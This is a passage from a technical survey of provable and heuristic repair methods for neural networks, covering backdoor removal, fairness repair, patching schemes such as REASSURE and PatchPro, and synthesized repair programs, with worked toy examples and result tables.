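In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a network's training so that a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, makes the network give a label the attacker chose. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally. VeRe reduced the attack's success rate from 98.47% to 0.38% on average, while the network's performance on normal inputs fell by 0.9%.

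After the repair, the trigger therefore still worked about once in 260 attempts. A region-wise certificate would be hard to obtain here even in principle, because it needs a property that specifies the correct output. The correct label for an image with the trigger depends on the rest of the image, so no single set of linear constraints can specify it for all such images. A provable method can guarantee the correct label for a list of triggered images, but its success rate on new ones still has to be measured.

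### Guidance by a verifier is not a certificate

VeRe uses a verifier's mathematics, and its full title calls it "verification guided", but it does not prove that the repaired network satisfies the property. The later ProRepair paper, by Ma and colleagues, classes VeRe as non-provable, along with repair methods based on gradients and causal models, and lists it as unable to repair regions. Three of that paper's four authors, including Ma, the first author of both papers, also worked on VeRe, so they were classifying their own earlier method.

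VeRe's own descriptions fit this classification. The abstract claims effective and efficient repair and better fault localization, but no guarantee. The short note accompanying the code, *VeRe* (2024), describes the same two steps, scoring the neurons and then optimising the problematic ones. The abstract reports that VeRe repaired all 36 of its safety-property tasks, but with an average generalization of 99.87%, whereas a proof over the whole region would have left no violations.

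VeRe computes its bounds before the optimiser changes the weights, so the bounds apply to the original network and not to the repaired one. A good score for a neuron means that changing it might help, but the score gives no information about the weights that the optimiser finally chooses.

Bounds can give a guarantee if they are recomputed for the finished network, as in the last round of the counterexample loop, or if they hold for every set of weights the solver can return, as in PREPARED. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* takes the second approach to repairing discrimination. In this paper, the bounds that "guide" the repair are constraints in a mixed-integer program that also includes the weight changes. Any solution must satisfy them, so the repaired network is provably fair on the whole set of inputs that the program covers. For other inputs, the paper reports only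 measured rates, which reached 95.93% on complete datasets and 93.16% across all possible inputs.

A method that uses bounds only as guidance can still lead to a certified network. Anyone can run a verifier on the network that VeRe returns, and if the verifier proves the property, the certificate is as valid as any other. If it finds a counterexample, the repair has to continue. Some methods combine heuristics with verification from the start. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a heuristic to allocate patches to a network. ProRepair chooses its corrections with linear relaxation but continues until a verifier has proved every part of the region.

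## Repairing early layers until a verifier certifies the result

ProRepair, which Ma and colleagues presented at the security conference CCS in October 2025, also uses linear bounds to correct the counterexamples a verifier finds. For each faulty input, it finds a small box of intermediate values from which the rest of the network provably gives a correct answer. It then trains the early layers to move the input's intermediate values towards that box.

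### Why change the early layers?

ProRepair splits a network into a feature extractor and a classifier, and changes only the feature extractor. The feature extractor consists of the early layers and turns an input into a list of numbers, called features. The classifier consists of the last layers and turns the features into scores. Ma and colleagues include one layer of activation functions in the classifier for small networks and two for larger ones.

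PRDNN and APRNN usually make their corrections near the output, because a change to an early layer can switch neurons on or off in all the layers after it. Ma and colleagues argue that this is why these methods' repairs can reduce accuracy so much. The classifier's boundaries between classes in feature space apply to every input. If a solver has to correct fifty images by moving only these boundaries, it may have to move them so far that images the network used to get right end up on the wrong side.

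The case study is a network with a backdoor. APRNN's repair left the features unchanged but reduced accuracy by nearly 40%, while ProRepair's reduced it by 1.5%.

However, every input shares the early layers too. Changing them moves the features of inputs that the network already handles correctly, and nothing in ProRepair's training objective keeps those features on the right side of a boundary. The case study doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of layers, because APRNN solves a linear program, while ProRepair takes small gradient steps across all the early layers. Running ProRepair's optimiser on the last layers would separate the two effects, but none of the paper's ablations (experiments that replace one part of a method to measure its effect) does this.

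### The preimage of a property

The preimage of a property in feature space is the set of all features from which the classifier gives a permitted output. For a classifier g and a list of constraints (c, d), it is

{h : c·g(h) + d ≥ 0 for every (c, d) in the list}.

An input satisfies the output constraints exactly when its features lie in this preimage. The preimage doesn't change because the classifier stays fixed, so repairing a point means changing the feature extractor until the point's features lie inside it.

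The small network N1 can be cut just before its ReLUs. The features are then h₁ = −x, h₂ = x − 2 and h₃ = 0.5x, and the remaining part computes

y = 0.5·ReLU(h₁) − 0.5·ReLU(h₂) + ReLU(h₃) − 0.5.

Suppose y must be at most 0.4. Where the first neuron is off and the other two are on, the preimage consists of the features with h₃ − 0.5h₂ ≤ 0.9. Each of the other seven activation patterns has its own inequality, and the preimage is the union of the eight pieces. With 100 ReLUs there can be up to 2¹⁰⁰ pieces, which is too many to list. Even deciding whether a given box lies inside the preimage is a verification problem, and Wurm classes such problems as co-NP-complete for ReLU networks.

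Researchers therefore approximate preimages. *PREMAP* (2024) uses a union of non-overlapping polytopes, and *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extends it to convolutional networks. Their inner approximations come from linear relaxation. If a linear function lies below a constraint throughout a box, the constraint holds wherever in the box that function is non-negative. The method then splits the box to tighten the bounds and cover more of the preimage.

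Ma and colleagues give two reasons for not using such tools. The tools usually need a bounded box to search, but feature space is unbounded. They also return polytopes with many faces, so finding the nearest point in one means solving an optimisation problem each time. A repair needs only one small box inside the preimage, close to the current features.

### Finding a proxy box

Ma and colleagues call this small box a proxy box. It extends a fixed distance r, its radius, from its centre in every feature. The search works as follows:

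1. Centre the box on the input's current features.
2. Use auto-LiRPA to compute a linear lower bound α·h + β on each constraint that holds for all features h in the box.
3. Find the smallest value of each bound on the box. For a box centred on m with s features, it is α·m + β − r(|α₁| + … + |αₛ|).
4. If none of these values is negative, the whole box lies in the preimage, so return its centre.
5. Otherwise, add up the coefficients α of the constraints with negative values. Raise the centre by r in every feature where the sum is positive, lower it by r where the sum is negative, and go back to step 2.

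Step 5 moves the centre to the corner of the box where the bounds of the unproved constraints have the largest total. This takes only additions and sign checks, so it needs no solver. If the verifier still hasn't certified the box after a set number of moves, ProRepair reports failure.

In N1, the input x = 3 has the features (−3, 1, 1.5) and the output 0.5, which is above the limit of 0.4. With r = 0.1, no neuron switches on or off within the boxes, so the linear bounds are exact. The first neuron is off and its feature stays at −3.

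| Centre (h₂, h₃) | Output at the centre | Outputs within the box | Whole box at most 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.65 | No |
| (1.1, 1.4) | 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.5 | No |
| (1.2, 1.3) | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.35 | Yes |

The second centre satisfies the property, but the search continues because part of the box around it doesn't. The third box gives the repair a target with some room for error in every direction.

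The fixed step can overshoot if the output has both upper and lower limits. Suppose y must also be at least 0. Starting from an output of 0.5, the search still ends at 0.2. Starting from 0.41 with the same neurons on, it moves to 0.26, where the box reaches 0.41, and then to 0.11, where the box reaches −0.04. It then alternates between these two outputs until it runs out of moves. A radius of 0.05 avoids this. The usual requirement in classification, that one class score higher than the others, doesn't put both upper and lower limits on a single score.

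### Why reaching the centre is enough

Once every faulty input has a proxy box, ProRepair trains the feature extractor to reduce the distance between each input's features and the centre of its box. Theorem 1 of the paper justifies using this distance. Let h* be the centre, s the number of features, L the distance from the repaired features to h*, and P their distance to the nearest point of the box. Both distances use the same norm, with an exponent p of at least 1 (p = 2 is ordinary Euclidean distance). The theorem's main bounds are

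P ≤ L ≤ P + r·s^(1/p).

The theorem also states that if L ≤ r, the repaired network satisfies the property at this input. To prove this, let vᵢ be the difference between the repaired features and h* in feature i. No single difference can exceed the total distance, so

|vᵢ| ≤ (|v₁|^p + … + |vₛ|^p)^(1/p) = L ≤ r  for every i.

The features therefore differ from the centre by at most r in each coordinate, which puts them inside the box. The search already proved that the classifier gives a permitted output everywhere in the box, and the classifier hasn't changed since, so the proof still applies.

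The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With 100 features and r = 0.1, a corner of the box is at a Euclidean distance of 1 from the centre, ten times the limit, but it is just as safe as points within the limit.

Ma and colleagues avoid minimising P directly because, they say, P and its gradient shrink rapidly near the surface of the box, so training could stall just outside it. This is true of the squared distance, but the gradient of the plain Euclidean distance with respect to the features keeps the same length right up to the surface. The centre is still a sensible target because it has a margin on every side.

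ProRepair averages the distances over all faulty inputs and uses Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, to reduce the average. Before each step, it runs the network on every listed input and stops once all the outputs are correct, whether or not the features have reached their boxes. In the example, this happens a third of the way to the centre, where the output at x = 3 falls to 0.4. For a finite list, the guarantee comes from checking the list, as it would after ordinary fine-tuning. The theorem explains why training should succeed if it can bring the features close enough to their targets, but it doesn't guarantee that Adam will do so.

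ProRepair doesn't need to hold an activation pattern constant, so it can handle any activation function that its verifier can bound. Ma and colleagues repaired backdoored networks with leaky ReLU, GELU and tanh, and corrected all the listed images each time. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, repairing the tanh network reduced its accuracy from 89.32% to 85.46%.

### Repairing a region

A region contains infinitely many inputs, so ProRepair has to choose which ones to repair. It first computes a linear lower bound, w·x + b, for each constraint that holds for every input x in the region. It then picks the input that minimises the sum of the bounds for the unproved constraints. Since the region is a box, this input is at a corner, and the signs of the coefficients are again enough to find it. ProRepair runs the network on this input and keeps the input if it is a real counterexample.

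Each round then has four steps:

1. Repair the current counterexamples with the method for points.
2. Compute new linear bounds for the changed network on every region. If they prove every constraint, return the network.
3. Otherwise, look for a new counterexample in each region that remains unproved.
4. Cut each of these regions in half and start the next round.

ProRepair guesses at the worst counterexample using only one calculation of linear bounds, but it may choose an input on which the network is correct, even if the region contains errors elsewhere.

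N1 shows how splitting helps. Suppose y must be at most 0.4 for all x from 1.5 to 3, and the verifier uses a slope of 0.5 for the lower line of the uncertain ReLU. The lower bound on 0.4 − y is then 0.4 − 0.25x, which is smallest at x = 3. The output there is 0.5, which is above 0.4, so x = 3 is a real counterexample. Suppose training lowers this output to 0.38 and then stops. Neuron b now receives 1.024x − 1.992, and neuron c receives 0.476x − 0.008.

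The network still breaks the limit near x = 1.95, where its output peaks at about 0.418. The new bound on the whole interval can't prove the property, but it is again smallest at x = 3, where the output is now correct. ProRepair therefore has no counterexample to repair and only cuts the interval at 2.25. The bounds on both halves are smallest at the cut, where the output is about 0.407. This point is a real counterexample that the next round can repair.

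If the network already satisfies the property but the bounds are too loose to prove it, the loop works as a verifier. It finds nothing to repair and keeps splitting until the bounds are tight enough.

### Choosing where to cut

Halving every side of a five-dimensional box produces 32 pieces, so ProRepair halves only one side at a time. To choose the side, it gives each input dimension i a refine score,

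RSᵢ = (uᵢ − lᵢ) · Σ|wᵢ|,

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the limits of the box in that dimension and the sum covers the constraints that remain unproved. The score is high if the dimension is wide and the bounds depend strongly on it.

Suppose a box has two dimensions, with widths 1 and 4, and their summed absolute coefficients are 3 and 0.5. The scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 4 × 0.5 = 2, so ProRepair halves the first dimension, although the second is wider. If the first dimension runs from 0 to 1, it runs from 0 to 0.5 in one new box and from 0.5 to 1 in the other, while the second dimension keeps its full width in both. The two new boxes together cover the original box, so proving the property on each proves it on the whole.

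### When the budget runs out

ProRepair allows up to 10,000 of these subproperties, each consisting of one box and its output constraints. If a split would exceed this limit, ProRepair reports failure and returns no network, even if most of the boxes have passed. It also fails if it can't find a proxy box for a counterexample or if training doesn't correct the current list.

The budget ensures that the loop ends, because every unsuccessful round adds at least one box. Whether counterexample loops end without a budget is an open question. If every box failed in every round, a single property would use up the budget in 14 rounds, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384. As with other repair loops, a failure doesn't show that no repair exists.

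Ma and colleagues say ProRepair's running time grows as the square of the number of layers times the cube of the largest layer's width. This treats the budget and the limits on training steps as constants, so it describes how long ProRepair can run before it stops, whether or not it succeeds.

If ProRepair returns a network, that network satisfies the property (Theorem 2), because the loop returns a network only after the bounds have proved every constraint on every box. ProRepair rechecks all the boxes in each round, including those that passed before, because changing the early layers can make any of them fail. Rechecking is especially important because ProRepair trains only on the latest counterexamples, unlike the counterexample loop in the previous section, which keeps the old ones.

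Linear bounds worked poorly on some large regions in the ACAS Xu tests, so Ma and colleagues also called a complete verifier, first when a run reached 100 subproperties and again each time the number doubled. ProRepair repaired all 36 networks, compared with eight for APRNN. The test used a stricter version of property 2, in which "clear of conflict" must be the best-rated advice. The original property only requires that it not be the worst-rated.

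### How much each part matters

Ma and colleagues tested the proxy box by replacing it with a single target found by gradient descent on the features. Both versions kept accuracy high, but the box gave clearly better results on new inputs similar to the repaired ones. They suggest this is partly because zero gradients can leave some features stuck during gradient descent, a problem that linear bounds avoid here, as they do in VeRe. They also point out that the centre of a certified box is surrounded by other safe features, so a similar input that lands nearby is likely to be correct too, whereas a point found by gradient descent may lie on the edge of the preimage.

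The size of the box matters less, within limits. The paper uses a radius of 0.1 for most tasks and 0.5 for backdoors, where the networks are larger. Repairs generalised less well with very small boxes. They also generalised slightly less well with a radius of 2.0, because linear relaxation loses precision as the box grows.

The refine score made region repair faster and more reliable. With it, ProRepair repaired all 36 ACAS Xu networks in an average of 150 refinement steps and 4.4 seconds. When ProRepair always cut the widest dimension instead, it repaired 34 of the 36 and averaged 357.7 steps and 7.5 seconds.

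The choice of verifier had the largest effect. Ma and colleagues tried 50 times at each of several region sizes to make a network robust around an image, using three methods of computing bounds. The least precise method carries only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron from one layer to the next.

| Method of bounding | Repaired with 20 free input dimensions | With 100 | With 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
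| Interval bounds | 49 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| CROWN-Forward | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| auto-LiRPA | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 41 of 50 |

The attempts that failed with interval bounds but succeeded with auto-LiRPA show that a repair was possible in those cases. Ma and colleagues name the verifier as ProRepair's main limit and expect better verifiers to make it more widely applicable. They also suggest extending ProRepair, which accepts only boxes as input regions, to balls, but the current method of splitting wouldn't work because half a ball isn't a ball.

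### Repairing unfair decisions

The same four researchers apply related ideas to discrimination in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, presented at the software-engineering conference ASE in November 2025. Their method, ProF, repairs networks that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether someone is creditworthy. For a person x, let S(x) contain everyone whose data match x's except possibly in protected attributes such as gender, race or age. The desired property is individual fairness, which requires the network to give everyone in S(x) the same answer.

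The property allows either answer. The network's answer is yes if its score is at least 0, so the score must be either non-negative throughout S(x) or negative throughout S(x). A looser definition of similarity also lets one other attribute vary a little, for example working hours by one hour a week. A network that outputs no for everyone is fair in this sense, so ProF also uses between 100 and 500 labelled training examples to preserve accuracy.

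ProF first trains every layer except the last. For each person x in a repair set of 100, it computes a box that contains the features of everyone in S(x). It then takes 200 gradient steps to shrink these boxes while keeping the error on the labelled examples low. ProRepair needs a particular target for each input, but ProF only needs the features of similar people to be close together. This step makes the network fairer but doesn't guarantee that it is fair.

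The second step provides the guarantee by changing the last layer, which ProRepair does not modify. A solver looks for the smallest change, measured in the L1 norm, that puts all the scores for each S(x) on one side of zero. A yes-or-no variable for each person determines the side, so the problem is a mixed-integer linear program with 100 such variables, regardless of the network's size.

Boxes alone would force the solver to make unnecessarily large changes. The paper illustrates this with a network whose inputs satisfy 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 8 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1:

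h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂),  y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂.

At (4, 0) the score is 0.2, but at (8, 1) it is −0.6, so the network treats two similar people differently. h₁ and h₂ can each reach 14, so the box includes the point (14, 14), where the score would be −1.8. No input produces that point, because h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 16.

ProF keeps linear upper bounds in terms of the inputs:

h₁ ≤ 0.7(x₁ + 6x₂) + 4.2,  h₂ ≤ 0.7(x₁ − 6x₂) + 4.2.

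Adding them cancels x₂ and gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.4x₁ + 8.4, which is at most 19.6. To make every score non-negative, the solver must change the weights by a total of about 0.129 with the box and about 0.098 with these bounds. With the exact set of features, 0.075 would be enough.

With these bounds, the solver has to multiply unknown weights by features that range over a polytope, so it can't use the end points of each feature separately, as PREPARED does for boxes. ProF uses linear-programming duality instead. For fixed weights, finding the lowest score is a linear program. Its dual is another linear program in which every allowed solution gives a lower bound on that score, and the best solution gives the lowest score itself. In the dual, the weights appear only in linear constraints and never multiply another unknown, so the solver can search for the weights and a proof of the lower bound at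 the same time. It handles the upper bound in the same way.

The guarantee covers S(x) for each of the 100 people in the repair set, and *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* reports measured rates for everyone else. The table shows averages over nine tests on four datasets covering income, credit, bank marketing and criminal reoffending. GRFT, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, takes known pairs of people whom the network treated differently and trains it to give both people in each pair similar outputs.

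| | Original | GRFT | ProF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair set: people with unfair treatment within S(x) | 9.22% | 2.78% | 0% |
| Same measure on the full datasets | 10.56% | 3.02% | 0.43% |
| Same measure on 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 1.31% | 0.33% |
| Loss of accuracy, in percentage points | – | 3.32 | 2.27 |

The rates of 95.93% and 93.16% mentioned earlier are the relative reductions in the second and third rows. The full datasets include the people in the repair set, who make up a tenth of the smallest dataset. A repair took 18 seconds on average. In seven tests with two protected attributes at once, the rate on the full datasets fell from 26.26% to 1.85%.

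*Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks* (Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same kind of property with a different method, FaVeR. It describes FaVeR as a loop that finds highly sensitive neurons and adjusts their weights in response to fairness counterexamples.

Random sampling can miss discrimination that a targeted search would find, so the ProF paper also reports results from four programs that search for unfair decisions. On average, they found between 5% and 16% as many after the repair as before. The results varied by network, and on the income network with race as the protected attribute, one program still found 74% as many.

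## Adding patches to a network whose weights stay fixed

Every method so far changes weights that the network also uses for inputs it already handles correctly. In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) argue that keeping the weight change small is therefore the wrong safeguard, because it limits how much the parameters change, not how much the function the network computes changes. They add that a later repair can undo an earlier one.

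A patch leaves all the original weights alone. It computes a correction h(x) alongside the network f and adds it to the output:

repaired output = f(x) + h(x).

The output cannot change wherever h(x) is 0, and confirming this doesn't require a test set. However, patching changes the architecture by adding neurons and connections, and sometimes a switch that turns patches on and off. These additions take memory and computation, and every further repair can add more.

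### A correction for one linear region

REASSURE, Fu and Li's method, repairs ReLU networks one linear region at a time. The network computes a single linear function on each region, so adding another linear function, p(x) = c·x + d, can bring its outputs there within the permitted limits.

Suppose the small network N1 takes inputs up to 4, and its output must be at most 0.4 for x from 2 to 4. This interval is one linear region, where N1 always outputs 0.5. The smallest correction is p(x) = −0.1. Adding it everywhere would also lower the output at x = 1, where nothing was wrong, so REASSURE multiplies its effect by a support network, which outputs 1 on the region and falls to 0 just outside it. For the border at x = 2, the support network is

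g(x) = ReLU(γ(x − 2) + 1) − ReLU(γ(x − 2)),

where γ sets how steeply it falls. With γ = 10, g is 1 from x = 2 upwards, 0.5 at x = 1.95 and 0 below x = 1.9.

A region with m borders has one such term per border, and the support network outputs ReLU(g₁ + … + gₘ − m + 1). This output is 1 only if every term is 1, so the input has to be on the correct side of every border.

A ReLU network can't multiply p by g directly, so REASSURE combines them as

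h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K),

where K is at least as large as |p(x)| for any permitted input. If g is 1, the K terms cancel and ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p) leaves p. If g is 0, both ReLUs receive a number that is at most 0, so h is 0. In the example, K = 0.1 and h(x) = −0.1·g(x):

| x | 1 | 1.9 | 1.95 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original output | 0 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
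| Repaired output | 0 | 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The output changes slightly between 1.9 and 2, outside the region, which is unavoidable if the repaired function is to be continuous. The result is still an ordinary ReLU network, though larger, whereas PRDNN's two channels can produce a discontinuous function.

REASSURE finds p by minimising the largest value of |p(x)| on the region, subject to the output constraints. Fu and Li avoid listing the region's corners by using the inequalities that describe it, one for each hidden neuron. With linear-programming duality, which ProF later used, each faulty region needs only one linear program of polynomial size, even with 784 inputs.

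### REASSURE's guarantees

Fu and Li prove that the repaired network satisfies the property and that a patch always exists. For a single region, a patch exists because a constant output is always available, as with APRNN. Repairing one faulty input also repairs the whole linear region around it.

The minimality theorem concerns outputs instead of weights. If the support network is steep enough, no ReLU network that satisfies the property and is linear on the region has a smaller maximum change in output than the patched network. A network with a kink inside the region might need less change, but the theorem doesn't cover such networks.

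Another theorem shows that, for a large enough γ, outputs stay unchanged on every linear region that doesn't touch the repaired one. Outputs in neighbouring regions may change near the border, but a neighbour that satisfied the property before the repair still satisfies it afterwards.

In practice, the repair may be less local than this suggests. When Chi and colleagues used REASSURE on 35 ACAS Xu networks, the repaired networks gave different advice on an average of 85.1% of 5,000 test points. They don't explain why, but perhaps the support networks were not steep enough for the theorem to apply.

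Fu and Li tested region repair on a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs and five hidden layers of 25 neurons. A separate tool found 87 faulty linear regions within the property's input box. REASSURE repaired all of them in 2.5 seconds with almost no loss of accuracy. PRDNN took 26 seconds, nearly all of it spent listing corners.

For large networks, REASSURE can attach the patch at a later layer, so that it corrects a region of features instead of a region of inputs. The locality guarantee then applies only to features, and two very different photographs can have similar features. Fu and Li tested this on a modified AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters. The patch corrected all 50 of the photographs they had listed, but accuracy on other images fell slightly, from 83.1% to 81.3%.

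### Conflicting and adjacent requirements

Tao and colleagues agree that REASSURE can always repair a single point, but they dispute that it is sound and complete when there is more than one thing to repair. Their simplest counterexample is the three points to the right of N1's last kink, which APRNN also fails to repair with its default settings. No single linear correction satisfies all three requirements, but REASSURE doesn't detect the conflict and returns an incorrect network. It could detect the conflict by solving one linear program with all the requirements for a region, and then report failure. That would make REASSURE sound, but it would no longer be complete.

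A similar problem arises if two input polytopes with different requirements cross the same faulty linear region. Tao and colleagues point out that REASSURE then builds a patch for each requirement, and the two corrections overlap.

Adding the patches together can also go wrong when two regions only touch, because both support networks output 1 on the shared border and both corrections would apply there. Fu and Li instead apply the first region's correction p₁ to both regions and then add p₂ − p₁ on the second region only, which leaves p₂ on the border.

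This works if both regions have the same output limits, but it can fail if the limits differ. Suppose N1's output must be at most 0.4 for x from 0 to 2 and at most 0.45 for x from 2 to 4. The smallest corrections that meet these limits are p₁ = −0.1 and p₂ = −0.05. The second patch then adds 0.05 from x = 2 upwards, and with γ = 10 it fades out between 2 and 1.9. The repaired output exceeds the left-hand region's limit of 0.4 from x = 1.95 onwards and reaches 0.45 at x = 2. A larger γ narrows this strip but never removes it. Repairing the right-hand region first would avoid the violation here, because the stricter correction would then apply at the border. But Tao and colleagues warn that the output at a shared border can also violate both requirements at once.

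The two papers partly address different problems. Fu and Li define a property as a set of inputs with one set of permitted outputs, so their theorems for regions don't cover adjacent regions with different limits. But they also claim completeness for pointwise repair, where each point can have its own correct output, and the three-point example contradicts that claim. Restricting a property to one set of outputs also excludes common tasks, such as repairing a "7" and a "9" together.

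### One patch for each neighbourhood

A robustness property covers a box around an image, and the box can contain a vast number of linear regions. REASSURE would have to list the faulty regions and patch each one. PatchPro, the method of Chi and colleagues, uses a single patch for the whole box.

PatchPro starts with images for which an attack has found a similar image that the network misclassifies. Around each original image, it takes the box of all images whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most r, and requires the network to give every image in the box the same label. An indicator checks whether an input lies in one of the boxes. If it does, PatchPro adds the output of that box's patch to the original network's output. On MNIST, each patch is a single linear layer that maps the 784 pixels to the ten class scores.

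Gradient descent trains the patch using a loss based on a verifier's bounds instead of sample images. The verifier, DeepPoly, computes a linear upper bound on how far each wrong label's score can exceed the right label's score within the box. The loss is the sum of these bounds' maximum values over the box, with negative values counted as zero. If the loss reaches 0, training ends with a proof that no wrong label can score higher than the right one anywhere in the box.

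N1 shows the effect of loose bounds on a patch. Suppose the output must be at most 0.4 for x from 1.5 to 3, and the verifier uses the bound y ≤ 0.25x, which follows from the relaxation in the ProRepair example. At x = 3 this bound is 0.75, so the loss is 0.35, although the true output is only 0.1 too high. A linear patch wx + b adds exactly that amount to the bound. Because the loss depends on 3w + b, gradient descent changes w three times as fast as b. It reaches a loss of 0 at w = −0.105 and b = −0.035. The patched network satisfies the property, but its output at x = 3 drops from 0.5 to 0.15.

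If the loss is still positive after ten training steps, PatchPro halves the sub-boxes with the largest losses, up to 800 of them, and continues training. It chooses which side to halve much as ProRepair does. After 25 rounds it stops and returns the network even if some boxes remain unproved, whereas ProRepair returns nothing in that case. Users therefore need to check whether each run ended with a proof.

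The switch makes the property much easier to satisfy. A patch that adds a large constant to the correct label's score would make any box robust without affecting any input outside it. This is close to a lookup table that covers boxes instead of single points. The output can also jump at the edge of a box. In the N1 example, it would jump from 0.15 to 0.5 just above x = 3.

### How PatchPro treats other inputs

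The proof covers only the boxes in the repair list. Where two boxes overlap, the switch adds both patches, but the training routine checks the original network with one patch at a time, so the proof doesn't automatically extend to the overlap. Overlaps should be rare for MNIST digits, which usually differ strongly in at least one pixel.

For an image outside all the boxes, PatchPro uses a heuristic and adds every patch trained for the label that the original network assigns to the image. For example, if the original network classifies a new image as a "7", all the patches for "7" apply to that image and to slightly altered copies of it.

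This rule assumes access to the image before an attacker alters it, but a classifier in use normally receives only the altered version. If the original network mistakes an altered "7" for a "1", the rule selects the patches for "1" and strengthens the mistake. Chi and colleagues suggest using a separate detector to recognise altered images and recover their labels. They also list as a limitation that misclassified inputs can receive inappropriate patches.

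### PatchPro's results

In the main experiments, PatchPro corrected every listed adversarial image or counterexample and lost no accuracy.

| Benchmark | Networks | Inputs to repair | Repair time | Does the method offer a proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 50 to 1,000 images | 13 s to 21 min | Yes |
| ACAS Xu, property 2 | 35 | The property's whole input region | 18 to 30 s | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 50 to 1,000 images | 4 to 91 min | No |
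| Tiny ImageNet | 2 | 500 or 1,000 images | 29 to 78 min | No |

The abstract claims "provable property-level repair for 100% cases across multiple high-dimensional datasets", but according to the method section, this guarantee does not extend to CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. On those datasets, PatchPro works on features near the end of the network, because computing bounds through dozens of layers would be slow and imprecise. It estimates the range of these features from altered images produced by attacking the network. Other images in the same input box can have features outside this range, so even a successful check of the patch does not prove that the repair holds for the whole box. The 100% success rate is calculated over the listed images rather than over boxes with a completed proof.

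Chi and colleagues also tested the repaired networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. It found no misclassified image in any of the repaired boxes, including those without a proof. REASSURE's repairs withstood none of these attacks on MNIST. REASSURE corrects the linear region around each listed image, which leaves most of the box uncorrected.

On CIFAR-10 test images that were not on the repair list, PatchPro kept the right label under attack for 93.4% of images with one network and 88.3% with the other. The best competing method reached 6.7%. PatchPro's two figures are exactly the original networks' accuracies on clean images, and the same match occurs on Tiny ImageNet, with 64.4% and 68.2%.

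The allocation rule would explain this, because it chooses patches that raise the score of the label the original network gives the clean image. An attack then fails whenever that label is correct. The competing methods did not have this information, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the repair would work in a system that sees only altered images. The rule would also explain why accuracy did not fall, since on a clean image it reinforces the label the network already gives.

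A single patch for all the boxes corrected only between 8% and 18% of the listed CIFAR-10 images. That patch was a linear layer applied to the network's last features, so adding it amounts to changing the last layer's weights. Most of PatchPro's success therefore seems to come from using a separate patch for each box and a switch to choose between them. Larger patches, with three hidden layers of 200 neurons, did no better and sometimes did worse, probably because the extra ReLUs loosen the bounds.

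On ACAS Xu, PatchPro used one patch per network, the same size as the network. It corrected all 5,000 further counterexamples to property 2 and left the advice unchanged on all 5,000 ordinary test points. An earlier method called ART, which trains the network's weights against verified bounds, also corrected every counterexample and was slightly faster, averaging 17 seconds compared with PatchPro's 21. However, ART changed the advice on 5.2% of the ordinary points.

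### Short repair programs

A patch doesn't have to be a neural network. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs*, insert a few lines of code between a network's early layers and its last layer. One of their programs, for a CIFAR-10 classifier, consists of three assignments:

v3 = v100 + 3.267;  v136 = v2 / v51;  v121 = −3.761.

Each v is a feature that the early layers compute, and all other features stay unchanged. The approach relies on attacks changing some features much more than others. If a vulnerable feature normally rises and falls with a stable one, the program can compute the vulnerable feature from the stable one and remove much of the attacker's influence.

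The search tool, DefEnSyn, chooses a handful of features from several hundred. It tries a million random programs with one assignment, then a million with two, and so on up to ten. It scores each program by its accuracy on 750 clean images and on attacked copies of them. When it generates longer programs, it favours features that appeared in high-scoring ones. DefEnSyn keeps the 30 best programs that modify different sets of features, and the repaired network picks one at random for each input.

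The table shows results on 10,000 ImageNet test images. The Square attack makes a limited change to the whole image, while Pixle and Sparse-RS alter a few pixels.

| Network | Attack | Clean accuracy, before and after | Accuracy under attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Square (L∞) | 79.72%, 79.52% | 7.69%, 77.38% |
| DeiT | Square (L∞) | 79.21%, 78.77% | 4.99%, 76.44% |
| ResNet18 | Square (L2) | 71.36%, 71.15% | 55.97%, 70.96% |
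| ResNet18 | Pixle | 71.04%, 69.98% | 10.71%, 40.75% |
| ResNet18 | Sparse-RS | 71.79%, 70.46% | 6.56%, 65.0% |

These are large gains, but Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen state that the method is neither sound nor complete. A program may leave some inputs vulnerable, and the search may miss a better program. The attacks were also black-box, so they could only query the network and compare the scores it returned. Picking programs at random makes those scores noisy, so an attack can fail even if a misclassified image exists nearby. An attacker who knew all 30 programs might succeed more often.

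On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a backdoor, a single fixed program raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 15.89% to 43.06%, while a random choice among 30 programs raised it to 34.18%.

### What patches cost to store and run

Tao and colleagues give a formula for the number of parameters that REASSURE adds. Its support network needs one linear function of the input for every hidden neuron, and the correction needs one for every output. With n inputs, each linear function has n weights and a bias. REASSURE also stores the number K. Their MNIST network has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and ten outputs, so each repaired region adds

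(784 + 1) × (100 + 100 + 10) + 1 = 785 × 210 + 1 = 164,851 parameters.

The original network has 89,610, so repairing one region nearly triples its size. A hundred regions would add about 16.5 million parameters.

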